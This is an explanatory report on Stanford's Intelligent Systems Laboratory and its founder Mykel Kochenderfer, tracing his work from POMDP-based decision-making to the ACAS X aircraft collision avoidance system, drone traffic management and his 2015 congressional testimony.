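# The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory: its origins, its founder Mykel Kochenderfer and its path from aircraft collision avoidance to AI validation

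## What is the laboratory, and how did its founder come to work on aircraft safety?

The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL) is a research group in Stanford University's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Its members develop algorithms that choose actions for aircraft, cars and other machines when sensors are imperfect and the future is uncertain. Mykel Kochenderfer, an associate professor in the department, founded the laboratory after joining the faculty in 2013 and still directs it. He will also become a co-director of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation on 1 January 2027, according to *Mykel Kochenderfer to Join the Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2026), an announcement from FSI, the university's institute for international studies.

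Stanford University says the laboratory's purpose is to find algorithms and analytical methods for designing "robust decision making systems". A robust system keeps working when a sensor errs or a pilot does something unexpected. The purpose has hardly changed since Kochenderfer was an assistant professor, when he supplied much the same wording for the U.S. House of Representatives' biography *Mykel Kochenderfer*. Both texts name air traffic control, unmanned aircraft and "other aerospace applications" as the main interests. Stanford HAI's *Mykel Kochenderfer*, a profile from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists automated driving instead of "other aerospace applications".

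The department lists SISL among eight laboratories for autonomous systems and controls. The others include Marco Pavone's Autonomous Systems Laboratory, Mac Schwager's Multi-robot Systems Lab, Grace Gao's navigation laboratory and Somil Bansal's Safe and Intelligent Autonomy Laboratory. According to Stanford University's *Autonomous Systems and Controls*, the eight groups together work on robust planning and decision-making, distributed control of networks such as robotic transport, and robotic exploration of places like the deep ocean. The department does not specify which laboratories do which work, but its description of the planning research matches SISL's own statement of purpose almost word for word.

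### Deciding under uncertainty

Kochenderfer said in an interview with Intel that decision making under uncertainty "is what our lab does". He gave the example of a driver whose view is blocked by another vehicle, with a pedestrian possibly standing behind it. The driver is uncertain about the present (whether anyone is there) and the future (whether they will step out), but still has to act. This report uses a version of that scene, with a parked van and invented numbers, to explain the laboratory's main technical ideas.

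Suppose the van has glass sides, so the driver can see a pedestrian waiting beyond it. A *Markov decision process* models the driver's problem in four parts. The states describe the car's speed, its distance from the van and the pedestrian's position at one moment. The actions are the driver's options, such as holding speed or slowing down. For every state and action, the model has a set of probabilities for the next state. If the driver holds speed, for example, the pedestrian might stay put nine times in ten and step out once in ten. The fourth part is a set of rewards or penalties, with a very large penalty for hitting someone and a small one for losing time. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the car got there.

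The aim is to choose actions that minimize the expected total cost over the whole drive past the van. This requires looking more than one step ahead, because easing off now changes what the driver can still do a second later. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, trace the framework to the 1950s and call the idea very simple, but say that applying it well can be very complex.

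A solution to such a problem is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state. Unlike a fixed sequence of actions, such as "hold speed for two seconds, then brake," a policy still gives the driver an action when the pedestrian does something unexpected.

Real vans have steel sides, so the driver no longer knows the state and has only evidence about it. The model becomes a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, which also includes the probability of each observation in each state. The driver has a belief, which is a probability for every state that might be the true one, and a policy now gives an action for every belief.

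Say that someone stands behind one van in fifty, so the belief starts at 2 per cent. Hitting a pedestrian costs 1,000 units. Easing off costs 5 and leaves enough room to stop. If the driver holds speed, the expected cost is 0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 2 units, which is less than 5, and the driver holds speed. Then a shadow moves under the van. Such a shadow appears 80 per cent of the time when a person is there and 5 per cent of the time when nobody is (a cat, a branch). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

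(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.25.

Holding speed now has an expected loss of about 25 units, and the driver should ease off. With these numbers, the best policy is to ease off whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 5 per cent.

Unlike this one-step sum, a full POMDP calculation also accounts for what the driver may learn by slowing down, since a slower car allows another look under the van. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the new belief in a state *s′* is proportional to O(*o* | *s′*) × Σ T(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*), where *b* is the old belief, T holds the transition probabilities, O holds the observation probabilities and the sum runs over all the old states *s*. Even a few states allow infinitely many beliefs. Most problems of practical size are too hard to solve exactly, so researchers look for good approximations.

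The decision to slow also depends on the penalty assigned to a collision. If that penalty rises twentyfold, to 20,000 units, the threshold for slowing drops to 0.25 per cent. The driver then slows for every parked van, even without seeing a shadow, because the absence of a shadow only lowers the probability to about 0.4 per cent. Kochenderfer made the same point to Intel with the example of a car that stops completely whenever it meets another car, which nobody would want. He said that trading safety against performance can feel strange to discuss, but that a usable system requires it, and that engineers have to settle the terms with regulators and users.

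*Safety validation* means finding out how, and how often, a system fails to meet its safety requirements. If an automated car replaces the driver and follows the 5 per cent rule, it will sometimes hit people, even though the rule is the best one for the model. Safety validation would show how this happens (a pedestrian behind the van casts no visible shadow and steps out) and how often (with probability 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.1, or once in 2,500 vans).

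Anyone can work this out on paper for a toy problem, but for a real system engineers usually have to search for failures in simulation. Stanford HAI explained in an article on autonomous vehicles that road tests come late in the design and put people at the same risk the engineers are trying to remove. Collecting a hundred failures of the van rule by brute force would take about 250,000 simulated vans, and a serious safety system fails far less often. In the Stanford HAI interview *The Evolution of Safety* (2025), Kochenderfer said that engineers need a statistically significant collection of failures before they can identify the ways a system fails and estimate the probability of failure, and that the many runs can be very costly.

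He also warned there that an unrealistic model can lead engineers to grossly underestimate or overestimate a system's safety. In the van example, if shadows appear only half the time when someone is there, the true failure rate is one in 1,000, and no number of runs with the wrong model would reveal it. Kochenderfer also doesn't think the target should be a failure rate of zero. An oncoming car on a two-lane road can always swerve at the last moment, he told Intel, so somebody has to decide which dangers a system must handle and which are outside its scope.

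### From Stanford to Edinburgh

Kochenderfer earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science at Stanford, both in 2003. His mentor there was Nils Nilsson, one of the early researchers in artificial intelligence. In the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Modelling and Planning for Learning Intelligent Behaviour* (2006), Kochenderfer wrote that Nilsson had greatly influenced him "as a person and as a researcher", and that many of the thesis's core ideas came out of their early discussions. He told Stanford FSI in 2026 that he had admired the university's work on international security since taking a class with the political scientist Scott Sagan as an undergraduate.

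Kochenderfer recalled in a 2016 University of Edinburgh interview, *Mykel Kochenderfer*, that Nilsson had suggested Edinburgh for his doctorate. There he joined the Institute of Perception, Action and Behaviour, with Gillian Hayes as his main adviser. He says the institute's friendliness and openness shaped how he advises his own students.

The thesis was about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards as it interacts with its environment. Kochenderfer chose *model-based* learning, in which the program uses its experience to estimate how the environment responds to its actions, then computes a plan from that estimate. He chose it because it generally needs less time and experience to do well than *model-free* learning, which estimates expected reward directly.

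His program, the Adaptive Modelling and Planning System, handled worlds with too many states to treat one by one. It grouped similar states and similar actions into regions, split regions that were too coarse and merged regions when the extra detail was not worth keeping. It then used its experience to estimate the parameters of a semi-Markov decision process, a Markov decision process that also models how long each transition takes. Because replanning from scratch after every change would be too slow, the program kept a queue of the regions whose plans most needed revision and worked through it as time allowed. It produced a policy, a complete mapping from states to actions, which Kochenderfer called a reactive plan.

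He tested all this on problems unrelated to air traffic, such as Taxi World. But the preference for models turned out to suit aviation well. A collision avoidance system can't learn by trial and error in real aircraft, because its mistakes could cause collisions. With a model, engineers can compute a policy before testing it in flight.

Kochenderfer also has an academic connection to POMDPs through Leslie Kaelbling, who brought them from operations research into artificial intelligence. She earned her doctorate under Nilsson, and her former student Michael Littman was one of the two examiners of Kochenderfer's thesis.

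While he was at Edinburgh, he also took part in an industry project at the Honda Research Institute in California. *Common Sense Data Acquisition for Indoor Mobile Robots* (Gupta and Kochenderfer, 2004) describes how volunteers on the web completed sentence templates about homes and offices, and how the researchers gathered the answers into a store of everyday knowledge for robots. After his doctorate, he interned at Microsoft Research in Cambridge. According to the MIT Operations Research Center's *Biographical Sketch* (2011), he had done artificial intelligence research at Rockwell Scientific before he moved to Lincoln Laboratory.

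### Lincoln Laboratory and the collisions behind TCAS

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where Kochenderfer worked from 2006 to 2013, is a research centre that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs with federal funding. It began in 1951 with work on radar and computing for air defence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, brought it into collision avoidance in the 1970s, after a series of midair collisions involving airliners. The laboratory's radar experience suited it to this work, because a warning device on an aircraft must first find other aircraft by radio. By the time Kochenderfer arrived, the laboratory had worked on collision avoidance for about three decades.

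The history of aircraft collision avoidance goes back to the 1950s, when air traffic was growing. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people in the worst commercial air disaster up to then. Congress held hearings, and the FAA was created in 1958. Better airspace design followed, with different altitudes for eastbound and westbound traffic, and controllers used ground radar to keep aircraft apart. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that these measures made flying much safer but did not end the collisions.

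Work on an onboard device had started soon after the Grand Canyon collision. Engineers first tried ordinary radar, which sends out a pulse and times the echo. It did not work well, partly because it could not measure the other aircraft's altitude accurately. They then turned to the transponders that most aircraft already carried. One aircraft sends a radio query, and the other's transponder replies. The delay gives the distance, and the reply can include the altitude. The FAA's first system of this kind, the Beacon Collision Avoidance System, was meant only for airspace with little traffic.

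On 25 September 1978 a Pacific Southwest Airlines jet and a small Cessna collided over San Diego, and 144 people died. The accident spurred development of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which kept the basic concepts of the beacon system and added features needed in crowded airspace. In 1986 another collision involving an airliner, over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people. Controllers and pilots had made mistakes in these accidents, and looking out of the window had not been enough to make up for them. Congress concluded that aircraft needed an independent safety net and made TCAS mandatory in the United States. Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must now carry it. Kochenderfer and colleagues call Lincoln Laboratory "a key leader" in the design of both the beacon system and TCAS, though they were writing in the laboratory's own journal.

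TCAS works in two stages. When another aircraft may become a threat, the pilots hear "Traffic, Traffic" and see the intruder on a display, so they can look for it and prepare. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, which instructs the pilots to climb, descend or level off, for example, but never to turn. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that their instructions don't conflict. A large set of hand-written rules determines when to alert and what to advise. James Kuchar of MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2025) has described the result as extremely successful but very rigid.

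Kochenderfer, a third-generation pilot, worked at Lincoln on models of the airspace and on collision avoidance. By 2011 he was technical lead for the algorithms of the next generation of TCAS, the work that led to ACAS X. In 2012 he and his colleagues explained why such a system is hard to build. The sensors are noisy, so the positions and speeds of the aircraft are uncertain. Pilots and aircraft vary in how they respond, which makes the next half-minute hard to predict. The system also has to balance safety against the smooth running of normal flights. These difficulties correspond closely to the observation probabilities, transition probabilities and costs of a POMDP. The same list opens the abstract of *Decision making for safety critical systems*, a talk he later gave at Oxford as a Stanford professor, which covers aircraft and any other system whose failure can kill people.

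## How did the work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory become ACAS X?

Midair collisions between jets had become very rare by the time Kochenderfer reached Lincoln Laboratory, partly because of TCAS. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate at one for every 100 million flight hours. But TCAS's logic depended on pilots reacting in one standard way, and the system often alerted crews who were in no danger.

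### Where the fixed rules fell short

TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and calculates when they will be closest and how far apart they will then be. If both the time and the distance are small, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming that the pilots wait five seconds and then accelerate at a quarter of a g. It picks the direction that gives more separation, and then the gentlest rate that gives enough. Many other rules allow for sensor errors and variation among pilots.

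On 1 July 2002 two aircraft with TCAS were converging over Überlingen, in southern Germany. TCAS instructed one to climb and the other to descend. The pilot who should have climbed descended instead, on an air traffic controller's instructions, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer and colleagues argued in their 2012 article that TCAS could have prevented this by detecting the disobedience and reversing the other aircraft's advisory from a descent to a climb. Engineers later changed the logic to handle that situation, but Kochenderfer and colleagues thought that making TCAS robust against unexpected behaviour in general needed a different design.

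Unnecessary alerts were a more everyday problem. The FAA's monitoring programme recorded TCAS advisories in the United States for more than four years. Of these, 51 per cent involved aircraft deliberately flying 500 feet apart vertically in good visibility. Airport traffic patterns accounted for another 15 per cent, approaches to parallel runways for 12 per cent, and controlled flights 1,000 feet apart for 6 per cent. Straight-line prediction explains some of these alerts, because it projects a climbing aircraft's path into the traffic above even if the pilot is about to level off.

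Some operators had to switch off resolution advisories on parallel approaches because TCAS interrupted pilots so often. The FAA also planned to use satellite navigation to let aircraft fly closer together, which would have made the alerts even more frequent.

### From radar data to a table of advice

The engineers at Lincoln proposed having a computer work out the advice instead of writing the rules by hand. People would specify how aircraft and pilots tend to behave and how bad each outcome is. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010), a report for the FAA, set out the approach.

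Engineers need far more close calls to test a collision avoidance system than occur in real flight. They generate simulated ones with an encounter model, a statistical model fitted to radar data that produces realistic situations in which two aircraft come close. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) described how a simulation then adds sensor errors, runs the collision avoidance logic and records the outcome. Lincoln's own model used 427,367 encounters from 134 radar sites, while earlier models had each used around 2,000. Engineers run the simulated encounters with and without the system and count the near midair collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The *risk ratio* is the probability of a near midair collision with the system divided by the probability without it, so a lower number is better.

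The advisories come from a Markov decision process, the kind of model used in the previous section for a driver and a parked van. Each state describes the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and the full problem may need as many as 10 million states. The actions are the possible advisories, including no advisory. A near midair collision carries a very large penalty and an alert a small one, with extra penalties for reversing an advisory or requiring a steeper climb or descent.

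The transition probabilities depend partly on how the pilots respond. Early versions of the logic kept the TCAS assumption that every pilot responds in the same way. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warned that safety can suffer when real pilots depart from that model, and they extended the method to uncertain responses. If every pilot is assumed to take exactly five seconds to react, an alert four seconds before a collision is useless and the best policy is not to issue it, even though it might save a pilot who reacts at once. The ACAS X model assigns probabilities to a wide range of delays.

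The computer solves the problem by dynamic programming. It starts at the moment of the potential collision, where it knows the cost of every state, and works backwards:

J_k(s) = min over *a* of [ c(*a*) + Σ T(*s′* | *s*, *a*) J_{k−1}(*s′*) ].

J_k(*s*) is the lowest expected cost from state *s* with *k* steps left, c(*a*) is the cost of action *a*, and T again holds the transition probabilities. The cost of a state is the lowest total, over all actions, of the action's cost and the expected cost of the next state.

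Each step reuses costs the computer has already found. The possible paths through the problem outnumber the particles in the universe, but the calculation took about 10 minutes on a single thread of an ordinary desktop computer in 2012 and produced a table of about 300 MB.

In flight, the system takes sensor readings every second, updates its probabilities for the true state and uses them to look up the best advisory. The table is computed as if the state were known, and the system accounts for uncertainty only during the lookup. This approximation, one of several that make a POMDP manageable, ignores the value of acting to learn more, but that matters little here because new readings arrive whatever the system advises.

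Regulators can also certify the table itself, and engineers can change the advice by uploading a new table without rewriting the code.

### Why it can pay to wait

The following example is invented and much smaller than the real problem. Relative altitude is divided into blocks, and an aircraft in block 0 at the last moment has a near midair collision, which carries a penalty of 1,000. With no alert, the aircraft stays in its block with probability 0.6 and drifts one block up or down with probability 0.2 each. "Climb" moves it up one block with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it where it is. "Descend" does the same downwards. An alert carries a penalty of 100 for each step it lasts.

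With one step left in block 0, waiting has an expected cost of 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 and climbing has an expected cost of 100 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 300, so the system should alert. In block 1, waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, while climbing costs 100 and removes the danger. The lowest expected costs with one step left are therefore 300 in block 0 and 100 in block 1 or block −1.

The computer uses only those numbers to calculate the step before. With two steps left in block 0, waiting has an expected cost of 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 100 = 220, and climbing has an expected cost of 100 + 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 300 = 240. The system should therefore wait, although it would alert one step later. If the cost of an alert is only 10, the system should alert at both steps.

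| Cost of an alert | Steps left | Wait | Climb or descend | Best choice in block 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 220 | 240 | Wait |
| 100 | 1 | 600 | 300 | Alert |
| 10 | 2 | 130 | 60 | Alert |
| 10 | 1 | 600 | 210 | Alert |

An alert cost of 90 gives an odder result. With two steps left, the best choice is still to wait when the aircraft are at the same altitude, in block 0 (210 against 220), but to climb when they are slightly apart, in block 1 (108 against 112). A single climb from block 1 usually puts the aircraft out of reach. A climb from block 0 usually leads only to block 1, where another alert will be needed, and the aircraft has a 40 per cent chance of drifting out of block 0 without an alert.

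Kochenderfer and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted the best advice for two aircraft in level flight in a simplified model. The alert region had a small notch at nearly equal altitudes, where the alert came later. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS has no such delay. Waiting lets the system detect which aircraft ends up higher. It may then avoid an alert altogether, or an instruction that it would soon have to reverse.

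### What the 2012 simulations found

The team tested the new logic on more than 100,000 recorded encounters that had triggered TCAS alerts. It also used the encounter model, models of particular procedures such as parallel approaches, and a set of unlikely but difficult encounters that engineers had used to stress-test TCAS. The design was shaped by both the optimizer and expert judgment over six sets of runs: after each set, experts reviewed the results and asked for changes, and the engineers adjusted the logic and ran everything again.

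ACAS X achieved a risk ratio of 0.0480, against 0.0896 for TCAS. This means that for every 100 near midair collisions that would occur without any system, about 5 would occur with ACAS X and 9 with TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues give the safety gain as 47 per cent in one sentence and 54 per cent in another, but their risk ratios imply about 46 per cent. The 54 per cent is apparently the risk with ACAS X as a share of the risk with TCAS.

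They also reported 40 per cent fewer alerts overall, though the counts in their chart seem to give about 34 per cent. Alerts fell by 56 per cent for aircraft 500 feet apart and by 78 per cent for aircraft 1,000 feet apart. In one encounter with 500 feet of separation, TCAS advised the crew to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, then two seconds later to climb, and then to level off. ACAS X issued a single advisory, "Do not descend", which probably matched what the crew already intended.

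On parallel approaches, however, ACAS X issued 38 per cent more alerts than TCAS. The team had not explicitly modelled these approaches because they carry little risk unless somebody makes a mistake, so the optimizer could not recognize two aircraft flying side by side towards neighbouring runways as normal traffic. Kochenderfer and colleagues suggested using a separate table for the aircraft on the next runway and the general table for all other aircraft.

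These were the developers' own simulations of an unfinished system. Later FAA studies found that the version for airliners improved safety by 20 per cent over TCAS and cut alerts by 65 per cent, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report from the US National Transportation Safety Board. The two sets of results may rest on different encounters, so they are not directly comparable. Still, the later results show a smaller gain in safety and a larger cut in alerts, which further tuning for pilots' convenience would tend to produce.

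### Who deserves the credit?

Some profiles name Kochenderfer as the creator of ACAS X. Lincoln Laboratory nearly did the same in 2011, when it gave him an award for "his development of a new collision avoidance system". He was then the technical lead for the algorithms, and his name is on most of the early papers.

Kochenderfer wrote the 2010 report with James Chryssanthacopoulos of Lincoln, and Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In 2012 Kochenderfer and his co-authors wrote that they had developed many of the important concepts with Kaelbling, Lozano-Pérez and Selim Temizer. They credited Neal Suchy, who managed the TCAS programme at the FAA, with seeing the potential of the new logic and organizing a programme around it. Wes Olson managed Lincoln's part and contributed to the concept.

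Jessica Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson wrote *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (2013), a paper on tuning the system for pilots and controllers. The *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* acknowledges people from the FAA, Lincoln and several contractors.

Kochenderfer left for Stanford in 2013, the year work on the first ACAS X standard began, and Lincoln engineers continued without him. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a Massachusetts computing centre, features one of these engineers, Randal Guendel, and reports billions of hours of virtual test flights. The record supports the claim that Kochenderfer led the development of the original algorithms, but not that he built ACAS X by himself.

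### A standard without aircraft

The FAA planned a first flight test for 2013 at its technical centre in Atlantic City. Engineers would replace the TCAS unit in one aircraft with a prototype and fly it towards other aircraft, some with TCAS and some without any collision avoidance. The prototype kept the old TCAS sensors, so that any difference in performance would come from the new logic.

ACAS X has since become a family of systems, with ACAS Xa for airliners, Xu for large drones, sXu for small drones and Xr for helicopters. All of them can use sources that TCAS largely does not use, in particular ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived position every second. The equipment that sends these broadcasts is called "ADS-B Out", and the equipment that receives them "ADS-B In".

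RTCA, the body that writes American avionics standards, completed the standard for ACAS Xa in 2018. As of January 2026, according to the NTSB, no ACAS Xa system had gone into operation, and the standard for Xr was still a draft. Boeing and Airbus would not install a system they could not certify for European airspace, and Europe did not accept ACAS Xa until *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* took effect in March 2025. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022, but manufacturers may keep producing existing ones indefinitely, and no rule requires airlines to switch.

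On 29 January 2025 a regional jet collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter had no TCAS. The jet's TCAS announced "Traffic, Traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision but gave no instruction to climb, because TCAS issues no resolution advisories below 900 feet during a descent. Its designers had set that limit to prevent false alarms from aircraft waiting on the ground.

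Lincoln Laboratory simulated the collision for the NTSB with different equipment. ACAS Xa would have given the jet's pilots their traffic warning about 8 seconds earlier, but like TCAS it would not have told them to climb, because it has the same altitude limits. With the limit lowered to 300 feet, ACAS Xa cut the risk of a near midair collision by more than 90 per cent, and TCAS cut it by more than 65 per cent. ACAS Xr in the helicopter cut the risk by more than 50 per cent with no change to the limits. These percentages are probably optimistic, because the simulated pilots always obeyed a first advisory after five seconds, the kind of assumption that had failed at Überlingen. Judging by these results, the altitude limit probably mattered more in this accident than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa.

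The NTSB nevertheless recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft that must carry collision avoidance equipment, and require that existing ones be retrofitted with it. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported that the board had never asked for this before. In a February 2026 letter, the NTSB also asked the FAA to study lower altitude limits and to require ACAS Xr in helicopters around the busiest airports once the standard is ready.

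The House of Representatives took up some of these points in a bill called the ALERT Act. NTSB staff first worried that the bill was too prescriptive and might harm the introduction of ACAS Xa, but in March the NTSB (2026) wrote that a revised text would address its recommendations. Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* that by late July the House and Senate had still not reconciled their competing bills.

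The FAA replied to the NTSB in May 2026. According to The Air Current, it agreed to update the standards, possibly including the altitude limits, but did not commit to requiring ACAS X. The next day its administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a Senate committee that the FAA had worked on ACAS X for a decade without giving manufacturers a "demand signal". The Eno Center for Transportation's *Administrator Bedford Updates Senate Commerce on Post DCA-Crash Safety Improvements* (2026) records that he praised the algorithms but expected a mandate to take about ten years. In the meantime, he wanted pilots to receive ADS-B traffic information on the tablets they already carry. The FAA has promised the NTSB a further update on all the recommendations by 31 May 2027.

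## When did the laboratory begin, how did it grow, and who paid for it?

SISL probably began in late 2013 or early 2014. Kochenderfer joined the Stanford faculty in 2013, and by October 2015 his House of Representatives biography listed him as the laboratory's director. Some online accounts date the founding to January 2014 but cite no document. The laboratory's home page gives no founding date, though it links to a documentary on the first ten years. January 2014 is plausible because a new professor needs a few months to recruit students and find rooms, but autumn 2013 fits the evidence equally well.

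### Planning for many drones at once

Much of the young laboratory's work was on drones. In late 2013 Jeff Bezos announced on television that Amazon wanted to deliver packages by drone, and two years later NASA's Ames Research Center was leading a project to manage the traffic such services would create. The planned system, UTM ("unmanned aerial system traffic management"), would do much of the work of air traffic control largely automatically, on remote servers. SISL was a small part of this project. The Stanford Daily counted more than 130 laboratories working with NASA, and *How Stanford Plans to Prevent Drones From Colliding* (Vanian, 2015) listed Amazon and Google among the partners.

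Hao Yi Ong, a mechanical engineering graduate student who worked on the problem with Kochenderfer, estimated that Amazon Prime's roughly 40 million subscribers could generate 130,000 drone deliveries on a normal shopping day. The FAA had 15,000 controllers for about 87,000 flights a day, according to *Software predicts and prevents drone collisions*, a version of Stanford's announcement in the trade publication Electronic Specifier. At the same ratio, Amazon's drones alone would need about 22,000 more controllers. The demand was still hypothetical, and Ong told the student newspaper that "there actually isn't a single profitable flight yet".

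Ong started from the precomputed table of advice behind ACAS X, which is practical for two aircraft. But several drones might deliver to the same address, or the fire department, the police and a television station might all send drones to the same fire. Each extra drone multiplies the number of states the table must cover.

Suppose each drone can be in any of 1,000 states. Two drones then have a million joint states, three have a billion, and ten have 10³⁰, far too many to store. In general, *n* drones with *k* states each have *k*ⁿ joint states. The number of possible actions grows in the same way. If each of ten drones can climb, descend or hold level, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of manoeuvres for every joint state. Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality.

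Ong and Kochenderfer avoided it by breaking a conflict among many drones into conflicts between pairs. Ten drones make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. A table for one pair has only *k*² states, a million in this example, and if the drones are alike, the same table works for all 45 pairs. A server looks up the best action for each pair, coordinates those actions and sends a joint order to all the drones.

The coordination matters because the best answers for separate pairs of drones can contradict each other. For example, drone B might be flying level between A, just above it, and C, just below it. Moving B carries a penalty of 1 unit, while moving A or C carries a penalty of 3 because their parcels are heavier. If two neighbours keep their present gap, the expected penalty for a collision between them is 20. It falls to 0 if the gap widens and rises to 50 if the gap narrows.

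The solution with the lowest penalty for A and B alone is for B to descend, but for B and C alone it is for B to climb. If B reacts only to A and descends while C holds level, the total penalty is 1 + 50 = 51, which is worse than the 40 for doing nothing. If the server instead adds up the penalties of both pairs for every combination of manoeuvres, the lowest total is 3 + 3 = 6, with A climbing, C descending and B holding level. This is only one simple way to coordinate pairs, and it is an approximation because the calculation for each pair leaves out the other drones. A third drone may change what the first two can safely do a few seconds later.

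The researchers ran more than a million simulated encounters of two to ten aircraft. They compared their method with others, including one in which each drone reacts only to its closest threat. Electronic Specifier reported that the coordinated pairs were significantly safer, with fewer alerts and faster decisions. The Stanford Daily, however, reported that decisions were quickest when each drone was paired with its closest neighbour and slowed as more drones joined, although the system could still reroute a drone within 50 milliseconds. A drone that considers only one neighbour would plausibly decide faster, but at 50 milliseconds the difference hardly matters, and the gain in safety is more important.

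Ong and Kochenderfer presented the method at the 2015 Digital Avionics Systems Conference, and their code is public. Altiscope's copy of the code, *Short-Term Conflict Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft Traffic Management*, includes programs for computing the table for two drones and for running bulk tests with several. Ong and Kochenderfer had not tried the method on real drones or dealt with sudden bad weather, drones that deliberately cause trouble, or communication failures. Communication failures seem especially serious because one server has to reach every drone. They expected a later version to go into NASA's final build of UTM, then due in 2019.

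Others were working on parts of the same problem. Vanian reported that researchers at the University of Nevada, Reno had already tested software linking drones to servers on the ground, with help from the delivery company Flirtey.

### The 2015 testimony to Congress

On 7 October 2015, two months before Stanford announced the drone software, Kochenderfer testified to the House aviation subcommittee. According to the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Ensuring Aviation Safety in the Era of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2015), the FAA had received 238 reports of drone sightings in 2014 and more than 600 so far in 2015. An industry group expected Americans to buy 700,000 drones that year.

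Drone sightings are a poor measure of danger. Richard Hanson of the Academy of Model Aeronautics, which represents hobbyists, told the subcommittee that his organization had reviewed 764 FAA records and found dozens of near misses, not hundreds. Some of the reported drones may have been birds or balloons. Kochenderfer explained that risk depends on both the severity of a hazard and its likelihood, and discussed each in turn without trying to settle the number of near misses.

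To judge how severe a collision might be, he compared an engine sucking in a drone to the US Airways flight that hit several Canada geese in 2009. Most consumer drones weighed less than a third as much as a Canada goose, he said, and drones rarely flew in flocks. He thought a drone might damage an engine, but probably not as badly as the geese had. He said he knew of no engine tests with the DJI Phantom, a popular model.

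Tim Canoll, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, was more worried. He said drones contain dense, heavy batteries, and predicted that a strike on an airliner would be "a significant event" whether it hit the windscreen, the flight controls or an engine. The batteries are a good reason not to compare drones with geese by weight alone. Neither man had test results to rely on, and the FAA was only beginning to evaluate the danger to engines.

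Kochenderfer used radar data to estimate how likely drones were to collide with aircraft, as he had at Lincoln Laboratory. He said the chance of a drone meeting another aircraft was negligible in large parts of the country, while in other airspace a collision was orders of magnitude more likely. This was an argument for measures that depend on where a drone is flying.

One such measure is *geofencing*, software that keeps a drone out of forbidden areas. Kochenderfer thought it could reduce the risk significantly, but it needs an accurate satellite position and an up-to-date database of the areas. An altitude limit is simpler because it needs only a barometric altimeter, which most drones capable of flying above 400 feet already had. He recommended altitude limits for those drones. He said that new owners tend to test how high a drone will go as soon as they open the box, and that a limit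 would help the naive ones and discourage the reckless.

He didn't claim that this would solve the problem. Another witness, James Hubbard of the US Forest Service, told the subcommittee that drones had flown into firefighting operations 21 times in 2015, and that 12 of these incidents had stopped the first attack on a fire. Firefighting aircraft work at about 150 feet, so a drone that obeys a 400-foot limit can still get in their way.

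The witnesses also disagreed about whether users should be able to override the limits. Canoll wanted drones kept out of restricted places by technology that nobody could override. Kochenderfer thought it would be a problem if a conscientious user, such as a firefighter, could not lift an altitude limit. The industry was still working out how to allow this, and he thought it was too early for Congress to require a particular mechanism.

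Representative Don Young of Alaska suggested a kill button that would shut down a drone near an airport, the way his golf cart stopped when he drove too close to the green. Kochenderfer replied that the drone would then fall and might hurt someone. Young said he guaranteed that anyone who lost a drone this way would not do it again.

Kochenderfer told the subcommittee that in the longer term, commercial drones would need infrastructure such as UTM, and that drones sharing airspace with piloted aircraft would probably need to detect and avoid them. The FAA had successfully flight-tested ACAS X for large drones, and he thought some of the technology might work for smaller ones. He also asked for more research of the kind his own laboratory did.

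### Students, software and textbooks

Kochenderfer told the University of Edinburgh in July 2016 that his first three doctoral students had graduated the month before. American doctorates usually take longer than three years, so some of them had probably started before he arrived or soon after.

One of them may have been Eric Mueller, an aerospace engineer at NASA Ames who finished a Stanford thesis that year with Kochenderfer as his main adviser. Mueller (2016) studied small aircraft with several rotors in *Multi-rotor aircraft collision avoidance using partially observable Markov decision processes*. Unlike airliners, these aircraft can stop in mid-air, so they can avoid collisions by changing speed as well as by turning, climbing or descending. Mueller found that a POMDP could match other collision avoidance methods on several measures, and sometimes do better.

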